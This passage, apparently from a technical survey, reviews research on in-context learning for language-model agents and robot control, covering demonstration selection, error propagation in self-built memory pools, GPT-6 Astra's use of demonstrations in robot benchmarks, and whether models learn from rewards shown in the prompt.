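|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% |
| One fixed, written by hand | 50.6% | 40.5% |
| One from the pool, at random | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| One from the pool, most similar | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| Two from the pool, chosen as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% |

Having any demonstration made the biggest difference. A random trajectory from the agent's own runs beat the handwritten demonstration by eight points, perhaps because the handwritten one was simplified and left out much of what an agent runs into. Choosing by similarity added another five points and improved reliability much more, so a relevant example seems to turn tasks the agent solves by luck into tasks it solves every time. Choosing two trajectories as a set scored only one or two points higher than ranking them separately, a difference of a few tasks at most.

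The pool also helped a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which solved 14.3 percentage points more of the tasks with GPT-4o's trajectories and snippets in the prompt than with the handwritten demonstration. On a harder set of tasks with apps that don't appear in the pool, GPT-4o's success rate still rose from 33.6% to 38.7%.

### Similar examples that don't help

Choosing demonstrations by similarity is easy on AppWorld, because the pool covers many kinds of errand and most are irrelevant to any given task. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether similarity can also identify the best among demonstrations of a single task.

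The policy is π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model rather than a general language model. It has 2.9 billion weights, and other researchers had trained it further to read demonstrations. At every control step, the program finds the four stored camera frames that look most like the current view and adds them to the prompt with their actions. The weights stayed frozen throughout the study, and all tests ran in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks.

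To check that the policy used its demonstrations at all, the researchers first replaced each task's 20 demonstrations with 20 from a different task. On eight tasks the policy had not trained on, the success rate fell from 26.2% to 0.6%. On twelve training tasks, it fell from 87.9% to 1.7%, so the policy depended almost entirely on the prompt even for familiar tasks.

To measure how useful each demonstration was, they drew 60 random sets of five from a task's 20 demonstrations and ran the robot ten times with each set. A regression then estimated how much each demonstration raised or lowered the success rate when it was in the set. The test compared different sets of five on 19 tasks, with starting positions that the researchers had not used for scoring:

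| How the five demonstrations were chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

Each row covers 760 episodes, and the gap of nearly 11 points between demonstrations chosen for usefulness and those chosen for similarity is very unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing by similarity did no better than choosing at random. In a task about putting ketchup into a basket, the demonstration that looked most like the test scenes ranked 18th of 20 for usefulness.

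Retrieving demonstrations by similarity finds the right task as long as the tasks look different. When Li and colleagues mixed the demonstrations of two tasks with different scenes, the five most similar ones always came from the right task. When the two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half came from the wrong one, because the retriever compares images, and an image of the starting scene doesn't show what the robot should do.

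Measuring usefulness takes a lot of simulation, at 600 episodes per task. A simpler search, which tries ten random sets for ten episodes each and keeps the best, got most of the benefit. On seven of the tasks, it gave 73.8% success, compared with 65.7% for similarity and 77.5% for the full method. With sets of ten demonstrations, the advantage over similarity disappeared, since any ten from a pool of 20 will include many middling examples.

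The study covers one version of one robot policy in simulation. Three other published versions failed nearly all the tasks in a preliminary check, whether or not their demonstrations matched, so the researchers could not repeat the experiment on them. The scores of individual demonstrations were also noisy. Rankings computed separately from two halves of the data barely agreed, and the scores were informative only when averaged over many tasks. We don't know whether general language models show the same pattern, but the score that Sarukkai and colleagues used gives some evidence that they do, since their text agents also did better with trajectories that had a good record than with trajectories that merely matched.

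### Fitting a rule to an expert's choices

*CB-Agent* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fits a scoring rule to the choices recorded in expert trajectories, so the step that picks an action needs no demonstrations in its prompt.

The method turns every step of an expert's run into a small multiple-choice question, with the situation so far, a list of possible actions and the one the expert took. The score of an action a in situation x has two parts:

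P(a | x) ∝ q(a | x) · exp(α·φ(x, a))

Here q is the language model's own probability for the action, adjusted so that long commands aren't at a disadvantage. The features φ are numbers from the model's last layer that represent the action in its context. The method learns only the list of weights α, which the researchers call a concept, and leaves the language model unchanged. It chooses α to make the expert's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights.

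Suppose the model gives "open fridge" a probability of 0.6 and "go to sink" 0.4, and the fitted term is −0.5 for the fridge and +0.5 for the sink. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its term gives 0.6 × 0.61 ≈ 0.36 and 0.4 × 1.65 ≈ 0.66. After dividing by their sum, "go to sink" has a probability of about 64%, so it is now the more likely action. The weights are the same at every step, but the features change with the situation, so the rule can favour the sink at one step and the fridge at another.

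This is only partly in-context learning, because what the method learns from the experts goes into α rather than the prompt. But the agent still uses a ReAct prompt containing the demonstrations to generate its reasoning and to decide whether the next step is a thought or an action.

The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on ALFWorld and two other text environments, TextWorld and ScienceWorld. A larger Qwen3 model supplied the expert runs, only two for each type of ALFWorld task and ten for each type in the other two. CB-Agent had the best average over the three environments at every size, 2.4 to 5.1 points above ReAct, and came first on TextWorld and ScienceWorld. It did not lead on ALFWorld:

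| Success on 134 ALFWorld tasks | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76.9% | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| Scoring rule with α set to 0 | 66.4% | 72.4% | 66.4% |
| CB-Agent | 76.9% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Best competing method | 79.1% | 82.8% | 84.3% |

The second row is a control that picks actions by the adjusted probability q alone. The fitted weights improved on it by 10.4, 6.0 and 14.9 points, so fitting them to the expert's choices clearly helped. But at two of the three sizes, the control did much worse than ordinary ReAct, so much of the weights' improvement there only made up for the losses from choosing actions by q. The net gain over ReAct was 0, 6.0 and 2.9 points, and 2.9 points is four tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. They also used demonstrations of the same task type as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule transfers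 to a new type.

### How mistakes spread through a pool

All the methods that let an agent build its own pool of demonstrations need a way to recognise a good run. AppWorld has tests for this, and ALFWorld reports whether the agent succeeded. Without such a signal, flawed runs get into the pool, and Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to copy them when the new task is similar.

To isolate the effect of errors in the stored records, Xiong and colleagues compared their driving agent with a copy that retrieved the same records, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. The copy did better almost immediately, and the gap kept growing when the agent stored every run. When the researchers put random errors into a starting pool that the agent did not add to, performance also dropped sharply within 500 tasks.

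One remedy is to have a language model judge each run before storing it, but the results were mixed. With the judge, the health-records agent reached 31.4% accuracy, much better than when it stored every run but worse than when it stored only the runs that matched the known answers. The driving agent succeeded 37.0% of the time with the judge, worse than when nothing was added to its original pool.

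The researchers also tried deleting any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times if the resulting runs were bad on average. When runs were judged against the known answers, this raised the health-records agent's accuracy by nearly four points, to 42.7%, and the network agent's by just over four, to 67.7%. Every record that the agents had added to these pools had already passed the same check, so some correct runs must be poor examples. When the language model judged the runs instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because it sometimes removed good records.

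Deleting a bad record doesn't undo its influence on the runs that followed it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this happens when an agent stores written lessons as well as trajectories. A wrong lesson leads to a wrong action, the trajectory records that action, and the agent may later draw the same lesson from the trajectory, even if someone has deleted the original. The researchers' design keeps the trajectories and their outcomes, but writes new advice for each task and then discards it. Averaged over three environments and three models, it solved 59.9% of the test tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that retrieved stored trajectories and 49.0% for one that retrieved stored lessons. The researchers acknowledge that the trajectories can still pass errors on.

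Stronger models don't necessarily solve this problem. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) traces how a misleading record comes to influence an agent's decisions, how it affects later steps and whether the agent recovers. When stronger and weaker models followed such records about equally often, the stronger models' success rates fell more in absolute terms, probably because they would have solved more of those tasks without any record in the prompt.

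## When demonstrations help and when they hurt: robot experiments with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, two groups each gave GPT-6 Astra one demonstration and let it control the simulated robot in the RoboDojo benchmark. One group found that the demonstration lowered the success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other reported that it raised the average progress score, which gives partial credit, by 15 points. That whole 15-point gain came from two tasks, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

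### One demonstration on 340 matched scenes

The negative result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had earlier ranked Astra, without any demonstration, above 40 trained robot policies. They released their control interface as RoboProbe. For the demonstration test they used 34 of RoboDojo's 42 tasks, each with ten layouts (arrangements of the objects on the table). They ran every condition once on each of the 340 task-layout pairs, so no condition had easier scenes than another.

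The demonstration always showed a correct solution to the same task in a different layout. The image version consisted of camera pictures, each with the grippers' position and angle at that moment, in the same units as the model's movement command. The text version described the same trajectory in prose alone.

| Prompt | All 340 pairs | 15 tasks with no success at baseline | 19 tasks with at least one |
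|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration (baseline) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 41.1% |
| Image demonstration | 17.9% | 1.3% | 31.1% |
| Text demonstration | 12.9% | 0.0% | 23.2% |

The demonstrations barely helped with tasks that Astra could not already do. It succeeded in 2 of 150 episodes of those tasks with images and in none with text. All the losses were on tasks it could sometimes do without demonstrations. The last column exaggerates these losses a little, because its tasks were selected for going well at baseline, and rerunning them without demonstrations would probably have given slightly worse results. The first column doesn't have this problem.

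In paired trials, the image demonstration turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. If demonstrations made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so chance could explain it. The text demonstration turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, a split that chance would almost never produce. Images helped on 7 tasks and hurt on 12, while text helped only on `press_by_number`, where successes rose from 5 to 8 out of 10.

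Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. If Astra already understands a task and fails because its movements are imprecise, an example adds little. Astra may also carry over positions from the demonstration that are wrong for the new layout. Their experiment can't test either explanation. The demonstration also had less to add than usual, since every prompt already described the task and its scoring stages.

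### How RoboICL organises the prompt

The positive result comes from Liu and colleagues. In their system, RoboICL, the demonstration and the model's own run have the same format, a series of records with four parts:

- the camera images and the robot's state before a movement
- the movement, as a list of small steps
- a "receipt" that reports what the robot carried out
- the images and state afterwards.

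In the model's own run, the receipt gives the number of steps the controller executed and how far the arm ended up from its target. A recorded demonstration has no receipt, so the software creates one from the recording. Receipts matter when a movement fails halfway. While building a tower, Astra once proposed 15 steps, but the controller executed five and refused the sixth. In its next note, Astra called for smaller rotations, and it later finished the tower.

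Each step has 14 numbers, which give each arm's shift along three axes, its rotation about three axes and how far to open its gripper. The robot performs 25 steps a second, and the model writes 5 to 25 steps at a time, so the arms move for at most a second before the model gets new images. In RoboProbe, one command could start a movement lasting up to ten seconds.

Requests to the model could contain at most 50 images. Each record needs two, one before and one after the movement, so at most 25 records fit. RoboICL uses all 25 when there is no demonstration and 24 when there is one. A long episode produces many more than that. RoboICL therefore keeps records from moments spread across the episode, plus the latest one. With B slots and a limit of T steps, the first B − 1 slots hold the records nearest to steps 0, T/B, 2T/B and so on. For example, with T = 700 and B = 5, the prompt at step 687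 contains these records:

| Target step | Steps in the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–15 |
| 140 | 133–148 |
| 280 | 268–283 |
| 420 | 418–433 |
| latest | 672–687 |

A marker shows where the prompt leaves out steps, so the model doesn't mistake two images from distant steps for consecutive ones. The software similarly shortens the demonstration to J records spread from beginning to end.

The demonstration and the interaction history compete for the same 24 places. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of dividing them on four tasks, with five layouts of each:

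| Demonstration records (J) | Interaction history records (B) | Average progress score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 57.50 |
| 12 | 12 | 80.25 |
| 16 | 8 | 80.00 |
| 22 | 2 | 60.75 |

An even split between the demonstration and the history worked well, as did a two-to-one split in favour of the demonstration. Cutting the history to two records lowered the score by about 20 points, even though it allowed the most detailed demonstration. The spacing of the history mattered less. When the researchers kept the first record and the 11 latest instead of records spaced across the history, the average fell from 80.25 to 73.50.

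They used the even split in their main tests. Two of the four tasks, Build Tower and Put Bottles, also appear in the ten-task comparison below, so the scores on those two may be slightly too high.

### Two tasks supply the whole gain

RoboICL scored 45.60 without a demonstration and 60.60 with one, on ten tasks with five layouts each. The table also includes RoboProbe's scores without a demonstration, averaged over 50 episodes per task.

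| Task | RoboProbe, none | RoboICL, none | RoboICL, one | Change from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build Tower | 16.4 | 16 | 100 | +84 |
| Fold Clothes | 76.4 | 4 | 84 | +80 |
| Pack Objects | 11.6 | 16 | 36 | +20 |
| Organize Table | 39.5 | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| Put Bottles | 35.3 | 70 | 73 | +3 |
| Imitate Sorting | 58.9 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Make Kong | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify by Language | 46.0 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
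| Arrange Largest Number | 68.7 | 71 | 58 | −13 |
| Classify Objects | 69.0 | 100 | 71 | −29 |
| Average | 42.2 | 45.6 | 60.6 | +15.0 |

With demonstrations, the average score over the ten tasks rose by 15 points because of two tasks, Build Tower and Fold Clothes, which together gained 164 points. The other eight lost 14 points in total, and their average fell from 54.50 to 52.75. One of the eight, Classify by Language, had no demonstration available, so Liu and colleagues reused its earlier score. Each task was tested on only five layouts, so one episode can change its score by up to 20 points, and most of the smaller changes could be luck.

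The gain on Fold Clothes is also less impressive than it looks. Without a demonstration, Astra scored 76.4 on that task in RoboProbe but only 4 in RoboICL. The demonstration mostly made up for a problem with RoboICL's way of controlling the arms. It may have shown Astra how to fold cloth in tiny steps, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

Demonstrations helped much more on Build Tower. Without a demonstration, Astra scored 16.4 and 16 in the two interfaces, and 12 in a third that Liu and colleagues used for comparison. With one, it scored 100 on five layouts and 80.6 in a later run on 50. The order and direction of approach that keep the arm from knocking over the existing tower are probably much the same in every layout, so an example can teach them even if the blocks start somewhere else.

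Apart from these two tasks, both studies found that one demonstration did not help on average and may have hurt slightly. The studies measured success differently, with Zhang and colleagues counting only completed episodes in the demonstration test, but that difference alone wouldn't turn a loss into a gain of 15 points.

### The gain from a better interface

Liu and colleagues also compared RoboICL with RoboProbe on 30 tasks in four categories. The Open tasks had no demonstrations, so RoboICL could use only its interaction history.

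| Category | RoboProbe, no demonstration | RoboICL | Demonstrations in RoboICL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 34.36 | 54.75 | none | 20.4 |
| Memory | 43.04 | 70.00 | one | 27.0 |
| Precision | 12.65 | 38.53 | one | 25.9 |
| Long-horizon | 21.45 | 44.11 | one | 22.7 |

The Open score rose by 20 points without demonstrations, so the gain must come from the longer visual history, the shorter movements, or some other difference between the two systems' interfaces. The 20 points are if anything an underestimate, because the researchers gave up on two of the eight Open tasks and scored them as zero. The other categories gained only 2 to 7 points more than Open, which is all the demonstrations would have added if the interface helped every category equally.

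But the interface probably didn't help equally on every task. Across all ten tasks, switching from RoboProbe to RoboICL without a demonstration raised the average by only 3.4 points, from 42.2 to 45.6. Excluding Fold Clothes, where RoboICL did very badly without a demonstration, the averages are 38.4 in RoboProbe, 50.2 in RoboICL without a demonstration and 58.0 with one. There is no single figure for the interface's share of the gain, but it accounts for a good part of the apparent benefit from demonstrations.

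*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, November 2026) started from the RoboProbe interface and tested successive designs on the same 111 episodes, which cover all 42 tasks. Keeping the images from the whole episode in a session of the agent software Codex, instead of only the latest two sets, raised the average score from 29.7 to 34.7. Stopping every movement after 20 steps (0.8 seconds) then raised it to 38.0. Most of the second gain came from precision tasks, because the movement planner occasionally produced a wild swing, and without the limit the swing finished before the model received new images.

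Wang and colleagues then added one demonstration to this improved interface. The score was 39.9 with 16 pictures from the demonstration and 35.2 with a text version listing positions and commands. They don't regard either score as clearly different from 38.0. As in the test by Zhang and colleagues, pictures did better than text.

The demonstrations came from RoboDawn, the interface in which Astra's success rate on RoboDojo had risen by 11.5 points with one example. That gain didn't carry over to the new interface. Wang and colleagues left out the written plans that accompany each step in RoboDawn, and those plans may have been useful.

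Demonstrations changed the robot's behavior in ways the average does not show. In a review of 42 episodes, Astra dropped objects 26 times without a demonstration, 20 times with pictures and 17 times with text. Collisions between the two arms fell from six to none. Pictures raised the score on Memory tasks from 49.6 to 70.0 but lowered it on Open tasks from 48.1 to 36.6. There are only six Memory tasks, but the Memory category also gained the most in RoboICL.

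In Make Kong, a task based on mahjong, a demonstration fixed one of Astra's mistakes without improving its score. The robot has to flip a tile and add it to a row, and one arm can't do both. Without a demonstration, Astra never passed the tile to the other arm. With a demonstration, it put the tile down in the middle of the table and picked it up with the other arm, as the expert had done. But it didn't copy the expert's last step, gripping the tile upright while pushing it in. It knocked over the row and scored 0.

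### Pictures, written steps and recorded movements

The contents of the demonstration could also explain part of the disagreement. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of context, using Astra and their own interface. They chose five difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the scenes of the LIBERO kitchen tasks, and ran ten trials of each. The demonstrations showed the same task in a scene that differed in some way.

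| Demonstration content | Success rate | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 1.19 million |
| First and last pictures | 46% | 1.45 million |
| Pictures throughout | 64% | 1.44 million |
| Written steps | 78% | 1.05 million |
| Movements, first and last pictures | 66% | 1.22 million |
| Movements, pictures throughout | 82% | 1.22 million |
| Movements, written steps | 82% | 1.19 million |
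| Movements, pictures throughout, written steps | 86% | 1.37 million |

Pictures alone did not help, and showing only the beginning and the end seems to have hurt. Adding the recorded movements improved every version. Each row covers 50 episodes, so differences of four or five percentage points mean little, but the gap between 64% and 86% is probably real.

In one task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a drawer, but without an example Astra went for another bowl on top of the cabinet. With the pictures, it chose the right bowl, but the cabinet blocked its grasp. Written steps led it to approach the bowl in a way that worked. In another task, a microwave door blocked Astra's usual grasp from above, and it changed the angle of the arm only when it had the recorded movements. Zhou and colleagues point out that it adapted those movements to the new scene rather than replaying them.

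Experiments on real robots give similar, though very limited, evidence. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on unplugging and reinserting a plug, with three trials per condition. The robot succeeded in none of the three trials when the prompt contained a video of the robot, and in two of three when it also contained the recorded actions.

This still doesn't settle the matter. The image demonstrations in RoboProbe included the gripper positions but didn't help, and the text version, which worked so well for Zhou and colleagues, did worst. RoboDojo tasks need two arms and often more precision than the tasks Zhou and colleagues picked, which had a baseline of 64% instead of 23%. Zhou and colleagues also wrote the steps as a procedure, which may be easier to follow than a prose account of a trajectory. None of these studies tried the same demonstrations in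 both RoboProbe and RoboICL, which would be the most direct test.

Some tasks may need examples of corrections. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a model given five successful human demonstrations still did poorly at folding a cloth and closing a lid. Adding short demonstrations of moments when the movement needs adjusting raised success on the tasks tested.

### A larger towel

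Liu and colleagues also tested RoboICL on a real one-armed robot, a Franka Research 3. It had to put a peg into a hole with 1 mm to spare, fold a towel along its diagonal, and build a bridge from two piers and a deck. They ran five trials of each task with each number of demonstrations. The average progress score over the three tasks was 14.45 with no demonstration, 63.33 with one and 78.89 with three.

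This is the clearest benefit from demonstrations in either of the September studies, and it doesn't depend on a single task. Eleven of the 15 trials without a demonstration earned no points. With one demonstration, the scores were 60 for the peg, 90 for the towel and 40 for the bridge, and with three they were 70, 100 and about 67. But these scores include partial credit. Even with three demonstrations, Astra inserted the peg in only two of five trials and finished the bridge in one of five. In the other three peg trials, it stalled at the hole, where the camera images hardly changed.

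To test whether Astra had learned to fold towels or only to repeat a movement, the researchers gave it the three demonstrations and two towels that didn't appear in them. It scored 90 on the first new towel. On the second, which was larger, it scored 40 and earned full credit in one trial of five. The goal was still a diagonal fold, but Astra often didn't adjust its movement to the towel's size. Liu and colleagues think it may follow the demonstrated motion too closely. Zhang and colleagues had suspected the same thing when their demonstrations lowered the success rate. The result with the larger towel is more direct evidence, though it comes from only five trials.

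### What the model gets from its own run

The interaction history shows the model how its own movements turned out. To test whether Astra uses this information, Zhang and colleagues interfered with its cameras or movements in eight `general_pickup` layouts that it could already solve. They didn't explain the interference in the prompt.

| Interference | Layouts solved |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 |
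| Images upside down | 8 of 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 of 8 |
| No head camera | 6 of 8 |
| One wrist camera only | 3 of 8 |
| Every movement lands about 10 cm off, in a random direction | 3 of 8 |
| Coordinates with reversed signs | 4 of 8 |

The random errors have no pattern to learn, so Astra could only look at the result and try again, but the reversed coordinates follow a rule. In one episode, Astra reached for a pair of scissors and its wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. Astra wrote that it had forward and back the wrong way round. Its next target was out of reach, but it kept correcting and lifted the scissors on its 19th call.

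These notes show Astra revising its idea of the situation during an episode, but Zhang and colleagues never removed the history for comparison, so it's unclear whether Astra needed it to do so. The tool description also gave Astra a clue by listing the reversed limits, such as a height between −1.565 and −0.7 metres. All eight layouts were ones Astra solved easily, and each condition had one attempt per layout.

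Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did remove the history in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*. They ran Astra on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, with an interface that reports how far each movement fell short of the one requested. They then removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran each task or layout once.

| Part removed | Episodes | Successes | Decisions per episode | Minutes per episode |
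|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and their results | 4 | 4 → 2 | 27.5 → 66.5 | 64.7 → 131.8 |
| Report on requested and actual movement | 10 | 9 → 8 | 16.7 → 35.6 | 32.5 → 58.3 |
| Description of the gripper | 10 | 9 → 7 | 16.7 → 51.6 | 32.5 → 68.3 |

The history test used four layouts of a task in which the robot puts a block in a box. In both failures, Astra picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful attempts to place it, with no record of having already tried them. These episodes each took more than three hours and account for the increase in time. In the two layouts that Astra solved with or without the history, removing it made one episode longer and the other shorter.

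Without the movement report, Astra had one fewer success, which could easily be chance. The number of decisions also more than doubled, which is better evidence that the report helps, because Astra had more trouble telling whether a movement had worked. Removing the description of the gripper hurt performance more. The description included the gripper's size and advice on how to make contact, and without it Astra tended to keep its initial angle when grasping. A few lines of text about the robot can evidently help as much as an example of the task.

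Huang and colleagues tested very few episodes, but Wang and colleagues found that a fuller history improved performance in their 111 episodes, and RoboICL did badly when it kept only two records. So the evidence is fairly consistent that a model controlling a robot should be given a record of its earlier attempts.

### Tokens, time and money per episode

A demonstration adds to the cost of every call, but it can still save money if it makes the episode shorter. Liu and colleagues measured both effects on three tasks, with five episodes per condition:

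| Task | Demonstrations | Progress score | Calls | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build Tower | 0 | 16 | 77.4 | 5.04 million | 58.7 |
| Build Tower | 1 | 100 | 40.2 | 3.27 million | 37.9 |
| Classify Objects | 0 | 100 | 55.6 | 2.63 million | 37.4 |
| Classify Objects | 1 | 71 | 62.6 | 5.57 million | 52.8 |
| Put Bottles | 0 | 70 | 64.4 | 3.25 million | 37.9 |
| Put Bottles | 1 | 73 | 61.8 | 5.09 million | 46.3 |

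The demonstration improved the score on Build Tower and cut the number of tokens by about a third, but on Classify Objects it lowered the score and doubled the number of tokens. The robot spends nearly all of an episode waiting for the model. In one layout of Build Tower, the average episode without a demonstration took almost an hour, although the limit was 1,050 steps, or 42 seconds of robot movement.

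The runs cost less than you would expect from their token counts, because 92.4% of the input came from a cache. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed if that text and everything before it in the prompt are unchanged. RoboICL puts the instruction and the demonstration first and leaves finished records unchanged, so most of each prompt is charged at the lower rate.

Wang and colleagues estimated the cost per episode, assuming that the provider bills all repeated input at the cheaper rate. An episode cost at least $4.94 without a demonstration, $5.11 with a picture demonstration and $5.84 with a text one. Their most expensive design raised the score to 50.3 without demonstrations, at $12.53 per episode. It gave Astra estimated depth images, let it write code to work out where objects were, and removed the limit of 100 decisions. The money might therefore be better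 spent on helping the model locate objects than on showing it an example, at least in these tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tried calling Astra less often. After every five steps, a small decision model called Jev used the robot's state, but no images, to choose whether to carry out five more steps of the existing plan or call Astra for a new one. On `general_pickup`, this cut Astra's tokens over five episodes from 4.95 million to 1.39 million, and successes rose from four to five. On Align Blocks, tokens fell from 9.53 million to 5.08 million, but successes fell from three to two. The researchers had tuned Jev's settings on these ten layouts, so the reduction in tokens may be smaller elsewhere.

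## Putting past attempts and their scores in the prompt

In-context reinforcement learning replaces the expert's demonstration with the model's own earlier attempts and their scores, so the prompt also shows what went badly.

### The loop, step by step

1. Give the model the task and let it make an attempt.
2. Record the trajectory and its reward.
3. Add both to the prompt, after any earlier attempts.
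4. Ask for a new attempt, and repeat.

In the small maze with the invisible goal, the prompt might contain these invented lines after two failures:

```
Attempt 1: forward, forward, turn right, forward      Reward: 0
Attempt 2: turn right, forward, turn left, forward    Reward: 0
```

Together, the two attempts visited every cell outside the bottom row. A model that learns from their scores of zero should try the bottom row next, while one that merely continues the text will write a third line that looks like the first two. The weights are the same in either case, so the difference depends on how the network uses the extra text.

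Song and colleagues end each prompt with one of two instructions: give a response completely different from all earlier ones, or give one that earns a higher reward. Their program either alternates between the two or lets the model choose.

### Improvement from a number alone

Song and colleagues gave the model only numbers labeled "Reward", without written criticism. In one test, GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that turns four given numbers into 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). The model had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards by rating, after each step, whether 24 was still reachable (0 for impossible, 1 for likely, 3 for sure).

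In a second test, GPT-4.1 mini carried out simulated school experiments in ScienceWorld, where the environment itself awards up to 100 points for completing parts of the task. The table shows each method's best result over all its attempts. In Reflexion and Self-Refine, the model writes comments on its own work.

| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average score |
|---|---|---|
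| Independent attempts, best one counted | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Past attempts with rewards | 90% | 88 |

Setting all rewards to zero, or keeping only the last three attempts in the prompt, lowered performance. Asking for a different answer each time, with no rewards, also did much worse than the full method. The method's gains therefore did not come only from producing varied answers and counting the best one.

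The most interesting test used 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model had to write each paper's abstract from its title alone. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent tries scored 0.44, while 200 rounds with past attempts and rewards in the prompt reached 0.59. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so the scores must have guided it, unless the gain came from writing longer abstracts, since this kind of score doesn't penalise extra words.

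Song and colleagues also studied attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier text. They attached random rewards of 1 or 10 to earlier attempts and measured how strongly each of 2,048 heads attended to each attempt. Attention was correlated with the reward in 597 heads, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-scoring attempts and others to low-scoring ones. The reward evidently affects the network's attention, but this doesn't show how much it changes the next attempt.

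Rewards are hard to obtain when the correct answer is unknown. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing answer with a majority vote. The method finds questions similar to the current one, has the model answer each of them eight times, and treats the most common answer as correct. The model reads whether it agreed with the vote, writes a comment, and eventually answers the original question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 7.9% to 18.8%. But performance declined in later rounds as the prompt filled up, and Qwen3-8B sometimes fell below its starting level. The method also adds written comments and a final vote, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

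### False rewards

If a model learns from rewards, false rewards should mislead it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Qwen3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. For programming, the prompt contained at most ten earlier attempts, picked at random.

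The four versions of the prompt differ only in the rewards. Suppose a program passes 80% of its tests. The true version gives it a reward of 0.8, and the flipped version gives it 0.2. The random version gives it a value drawn from the rewards the model had earned, and the last version leaves the reward out.

The model clearly did better when the prompt included past attempts with their true rewards than when it included no past attempts. It improved by about the same amount when the rewards were random or left out, and by nearly as much when they were flipped. None of the six comparisons between true rewards and random or missing ones was statistically significant, but the uncertainty is considerable. On HumanEval+, true rewards could have been anywhere from 6 points worse to 13 points better than no rewards.

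In these runs, each kind of reward also led to different attempts, which changed the later prompts. To remove this effect, Kwon and colleagues kept the same five attempts for each problem and changed only their labels. They tested six models on 30 problems from both programming sets, for a total of 360 problem-model combinations.

| Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Past attempts with true rewards did not help | 213 (59.2%) |
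| They helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 (36.9%) |
| They helped, and true rewards beat both | 14 (3.9%) |

The figure of 14 in 360 somewhat overstates the case against rewards. In 213 of the combinations, past attempts did not help, so there was no gain that could have come from the labels. A fairer share is 14 of the remaining 147. Even that is suspiciously low, because if labels had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would come first of the three in about a third of the 147, or 49. Ties were probably common, for example when a model passed every test whatever the labels, and a tie counts against the true rewards.

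### How strongly an attempt attracts the next one

To see what the model does with each attempt, Kwon and colleagues measured how much more likely an attempt becomes when the prompt shows it. They put ten attempts in the prompt and calculated how probable Qwen3.5-9B found the text of one of them, τ. Then they removed τ and calculated the probability again:

Δ(τ) = log π(τ | prompt with τ) − log π(τ | prompt without τ)

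Both terms are averages per token. For the lowest-scoring attempt, shown without any rewards, Δ was 0.416, which means each token became about 1.5 times as probable on average (e^0.416 ≈ 1.52). Adding the true, low reward reduced Δ to 0.360, while falsely labelling the attempt as the best raised it to 0.474.

Both changes are measured against an unlabelled attempt and go in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but neither exceeds 0.058, about 14% of the 0.416 effect of showing the attempt. The difference between the true label and the false one is 0.114, or 27% of that effect, so the reward still has much less influence than the attempt itself.

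The researchers also had the model write 500 programs under each condition and counted how many had the same structure as an attempt in the prompt.

| Prompt | Repeats the lowest-scoring attempt | Repeats the highest-scoring attempt | Repeats any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
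| Every reward set to 0 | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| Instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |

With no past attempts in the prompt, the model still wrote one of the ten programs 16.3% of the time, because it had produced them itself. Including the ten programs in the prompt doubled that rate. Telling the model that all ten had failed, or telling it not to imitate failures, hardly lowered the rate.

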